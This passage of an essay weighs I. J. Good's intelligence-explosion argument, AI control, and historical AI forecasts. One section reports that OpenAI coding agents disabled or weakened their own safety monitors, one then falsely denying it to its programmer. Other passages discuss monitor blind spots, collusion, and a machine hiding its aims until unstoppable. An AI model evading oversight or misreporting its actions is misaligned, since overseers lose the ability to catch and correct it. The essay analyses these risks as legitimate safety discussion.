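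A more practical argument is that people will learn to control machines by using them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work on long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI's staff began using it, it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, gave users more control over it, and then restored limited access.

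Engineers have made most machines safer this way, and it also bears on Good's remark about lemmings. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that the company had taken away a system its staff loved, even though this slowed its research. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, was glad about the pause but thought it a bad sign that such a decision counted as good news. He warned that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching one problem after another.

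Whether he is right depends on what the failures are like. Repair works when people notice a failure, survive it and learn something that applies to the next model. It stops working at the first failure that people cannot reverse. Control can therefore improve along with the models' ability for a long time and still be lost through a single failure. Minsky, quoted in Playboy in 1968, thought it unreasonable to suppose that people could always compete with machines "in wit and wisdom".

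People may not have to compete alone, because they can use some machines to watch others. OpenAI already does this. According to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, one of the company's models has reviewed tens of millions of interactions by its coding agents, more than any human staff could read, and flagged actions that depart from what users intended or break company rules.

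Several monitors can be far better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10 per cent of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad action in a thousand gets past all three. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of bad actions, at least fifty in a thousand get past, and adding more monitors of the same kind barely helps. Models from one company are likely to share some blind spots because they learn from similar data. Worse, as Good's merging machines suggest, the monitors might cooperate with the machines they are supposed to watch.

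### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, both doing internal coding jobs, had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch them misbehaving. As The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat, and switched off safety alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, the other removed its own monitor during a job and then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

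OpenAI admitted that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times. The agents might have followed their instructions too zealously, or they might have had a tendency to evade monitoring.

Overzealousness would explain fairly well why the agent switched off the alerts. An agent ordered not to send messages might treat an alert as a message, following its orders too far, as the sorcerer's broom did when it kept fetching water. This explanation is only partly reassuring. Wiener warned that an obedient machine could be dangerous, and an alert switched off through excessive obedience is as useless as one switched off to avoid detection.

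The false denial is harder to interpret. The agent may have removed the monitor without registering it, in which case its answer was a mistake rather than a lie. Either way, a person asked a machine about its own supervision and got a wrong answer, which is a small, real example of the trouble with Good's docility condition. OpenAI could not rely on the agent's answer and needed another way to find out what had happened.

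The case also shows how hard it is to follow Good's advice about watching a machine's motivation. OpenAI built these agents and could study what they had done, yet it could not tell whether they were overzealous or evasive. One way to find out is to compare how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other software that gets in their way as much. Overzealous agents should remove both about equally often, while evasive ones should remove monitors more often, especially when they have something to hide.

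Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents. They still matter because the agents interfered with a monitoring system, and the plan to have machines watch other machines depends on the monitor staying on. Rao (2026) observed in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that even the safeguards people build to contain AI are vulnerable to it.

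These accounts don't show what an ultraintelligent machine would do. None of them describes a machine like Good's, which patiently secures its own operators years before it needs them. A much cleverer machine might cause fewer accidents of this kind, because it would understand that an order to stop sending messages was not an order to switch off the alarms. But if its aims were wrong, the same understanding would help it behave well until nobody could stop it. The incidents of 2026 are also a biased sample, because companies can disclose only what they have noticed. An ultraintelligent machine might hide its actions well enough to stay out of that sample, unlike the agent that gave a programmer a false answer.

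## Were the warnings too early?

Between 1959 and 1970, Good published at least four forecasts of when very intelligent machines would arrive, and all four dates passed without one. Because he was so wrong about the timing, readers can reasonably question his claims about the explosion and about control.

The forecasts made by Good and the others were not all about the same thing. Some put a date on a machine that could match people, and others on one that would surpass them or set off an explosion. The main ones, with their outcomes by December 2026, are:

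| Forecast | What would happen | When | Explosion? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer does well in a five-minute imitation game | About 2000 | No | About 25 years late |
| Turing, 1952 | A computer has a chance with "no questions barred" | 2052 or later | No | Open |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Soon after | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines redesign themselves and science explodes | 1978 | Yes | Missed |
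| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Yes | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Soon after | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1973–1978 | Within months | Missed, if he said it |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Soon after | Open |
| Hawking, 2015 | Computers overtake people | By 2115 | No date given | Open |

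### Turing's two tests

In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing (1950) thought that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would play it well. He expected an average interrogator to have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent from guessing.

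Computers had the storage Turing asked for long before any program was reported to pass his test. Years after his deadline, the BBC's *Alan Turing* noted that an iPhone had more than 500 times that capacity, yet passing the test still seemed a long way off. In 2025, according to HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*, researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had effectively passed.

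In the 1952 broadcast, Turing described a harder test in which a jury replaced the single interrogator and the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, according to the summary of Turing and Braithwaite. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot therefore calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. Proudfoot is right about the jury test, but Turing did give that date for the five-minute test.

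Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now do so routinely, but others still dispute it. None of these forecasts was about machines taking control. The only time limit he gave for that was a thousand years, on the radio in 1951.

### Good's moving date

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. Good's forecasts were more hedged than a list of dates suggests. In the 1959 lecture, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. His guess was conditional on somebody building one within a hundred years, which he considered "odds on". If "odds on" meant a 60 per cent chance, and he was two-thirds sure of his range, he gave the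 years from 1972 to 1989 only a 40 per cent chance.

In 1962 Good gave 1978 as his guess for the date, "for what it is worth", and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The guess covered "all this", which included the explosive development of science and apparently even the merging of the American and Russian machines. But he added that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work needing a little intelligence and an enormous memory, which is a fair description of the language models of the early 2020s.

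By 1970 Good had moved his date for the machine to "c. 1994 ± 10", about 24 years away. He had put it 20 years away in 1959 and 16 years away in 1962.

A single wrong prediction would prove little against someone who said only "more probable than not". Four wrong predictions are worse, but not as bad as four independent ones would be, because they all relied on the same assumption that people would get through the hard part of building a mind within a generation or so.

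### A quotation that Minsky denied

In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and many years later called the quotation "made up". Darrach's article was careless in other ways. He gave Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely manage a straight corridor, could travel about the Moon for months without direction from Earth. Muehlhauser found many reasons to doubt the article's accuracy, so the forecast is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. He was certainly too optimistic, though. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial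 intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

### Vinge and Hawking

Vinge's forecast is the most interesting of those still open because it expires soon. In 1993 he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. So that his own deadline would not keep moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

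He also expected critics of machine intelligence to enjoy "good press" until computers were as powerful as a brain. Forecasters could use this claim to excuse a machine that fails to appear, but he set an end date for his forecast, so he can't use the excuse indefinitely.

Hawking took much less of a risk, because hardly anyone in his audience will live to see whether he was right. He told a conference in London in May 2015 that computers would overtake people within the next hundred years.

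### The record of AI predictions

The people who warned of an intelligence explosion were no worse at predicting dates than most AI forecasters. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, had collected them. The predictions looked little better than random guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, as Good's did in 1959, 1962 and 1970.

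Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone forecasting a machine twenty years away gets almost no feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, such as the steady improvement of computer chips, and people can predict it fairly well. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows when that will come. Turing's forecast depended on both, which may be why the storage he predicted arrived early and the program arrived late.

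Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. A proof was found with AI in November 2026.

The 95 predictions are not a fair sample of informed opinion. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70 per cent of them come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. About 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take longer. So even near the height of the early enthusiasm, most people in or near the field did not expect such machines within 20 years.

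### The case against early warnings

Turing wrote in 1950 that "no harm can result" from publishing conjectures if an author clearly distinguishes them from proved facts, and that conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

Critics of the warnings have good reason to disagree. Good's dates were almost the only part of his argument that anyone could check in his lifetime, and they were wrong for a reason that affects the rest. He expected the machine soon partly because he thought the step from an ordinary mind to Newton's would take little extra work, and he expected an explosion because he thought further steps would be easy too. He underestimated by decades how hard it is for people to build an intelligent machine, so he may also have underestimated how hard it would be for that machine to build a better one.

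The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a sceptic, judged the field much better at the time. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, he compared AI research to alchemy in a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He had no background in computing, but he noticed a pattern of early successes leading to lofty claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues were struck that he did so much better than the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, who were as expert as anyone could be.

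False alarms can also make people stop listening. Muehlhauser found that few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because earlier predictions had failed so badly. He knows of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that scores such predictions, still lists Good's forecast as closed and incorrect.

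Finally, concern about future machines takes attention away from present ones. Ng made this complaint about jobs, but it applies to other problems too. If a bank's software wrongly refuses people loans, they need help now, and a government that spends its time on hypothetical machines may never help them.

These are serious objections, but early warnings about control are only partly to blame. The claims that embarrassed the field were mostly predictions of what machines would soon be able to do, and hardly anyone had noticed Good's remarks about safeguards. As late as 2014, Hawking counted four small institutes working on the dangers, so that work was taking little money or effort from other problems. The objection about present harms has more force now that governments take the subject seriously, though present harms and problems of control have begun to overlap. The OpenAI agents that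 weakened their own monitoring in 2026, for example, were doing routine work for a company.

### An argument without a date

Good argued that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it will design even better ones. That argument may be right even if he was wrong about when people would build the first such machine.

One of Good's undated predictions has held up fairly well. In 1962 he wrote that people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language if, and only if, nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because translation required a deep analysis of meaning. Large language models now do both, and the two abilities matured at around the same time. Dreyfus was right about the 1960s and judged timing better than Good did, but he was no better at judging what machines could eventually do. He thought computers could not deal with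 the ambiguity of human language, which large language models handle well.

This reply shows that a missed date does not refute the argument, but it does not show that the argument is true or support Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The critics' best point still stands, because Good judged what would follow from the first machine using the same sense of what was easy that had misled him about the date.

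### An association for 1980

In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good wrote that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the consequences would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to consider it. This case for acting early did not require anyone to trust his forecast. For this reason he proposed an association and wanted the safeguards discussed by 1980.

His 1980 deadline for finishing the discussion fits his forecast. He estimated that the machine would most likely arrive in 1994 but might arrive as early as 1984.

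An argument from a small chance of disaster can justify too much, since almost any imaginable disaster would be enormous if it happened. Such an argument needs some evidence that the chance is not negligible, and the 1972 survey provides a little. If more than a quarter of the specialists expected human-level machines by 1992, a few people could reasonably have spent their time studying what would follow.

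Whether the chance justifies a precaution also depends on what the precaution would sacrifice. At $1 million a year from 1970, Good's association would have cost only $56 million by 2026, a fifth of what he once thought somebody might pay towards building the machine. A ban on computer research in 1970 would have deprived the world of decades of useful computing to prevent something that was at least half a century away. The more a precaution sacrifices, the more the date matters, so the conditional argument is enough to justify Good's association but not everything people have since used it to support.

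It is unclear whether the association would have achieved much. As Ng's joke about Mars suggests, detailed safety rules for the computers of 1970 would probably be useless today. But Good's account, in the same paper, of how a machine might get round the off switch did not depend on the machine's design, so work of that kind would have stayed useful. Nobody started the association, and 1980 passed without the discussion Good had hoped for.

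### How close are the machines of 2026?

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is extremely demanding. A machine does not qualify if anyone can still match it in even one intellectual activity.

By late 2026, machines had solved mathematical problems that no person had. These include the Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in October, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026).

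The same generation of machines often fails at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, which means it did worse than the professional on nearly six projects in ten. Those professionals need not have been among the cleverest people in their field, so the model is far from meeting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

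Wiener's remark that a machine can learn only where there is a clear test of success may explain why a machine could settle a famous conjecture before it could reliably satisfy a client. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has written a program that can test whether a client will like a design.

The gap is closing quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In thirteen months the odds of success rose by a factor of 27, from about 0.026 successes per failure to about 0.7. If they rose by the same factor again, the score would be about 95 per cent. There is no guarantee of that, and even a perfect score would show only that the machine was as good as professionals at this kind of work.

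However, an explosion requires only a machine that is excellent at AI research, not one that meets Good's definition. OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents can finish are a better guide to that ability than the index.

Current forecasts have much shorter timelines than Good's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a machine as broadly capable as a person. Hassabis, another co-founder, defines it as having the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

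Such predictions have a poor record, so Legg's and Hassabis's expertise is not a strong reason to believe them, and both have an interest in the success of a company that is trying to build the machine they predict. But they are in a better position to forecast than Good was. Legg is looking little more than a year ahead and Hassabis two or three, while Good was looking about twenty years ahead, and they see new results every month that could prove them wrong.

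Both forecasts are about machines matching people, and neither gives a date for an intelligence explosion. Hassabis has proposed a test closer to Good's standard, in which researchers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A machine that passed would have matched one of the cleverest people who ever lived at what he did best. To be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, it would still have to far surpass everyone, including Einstein, at every intellectual activity.
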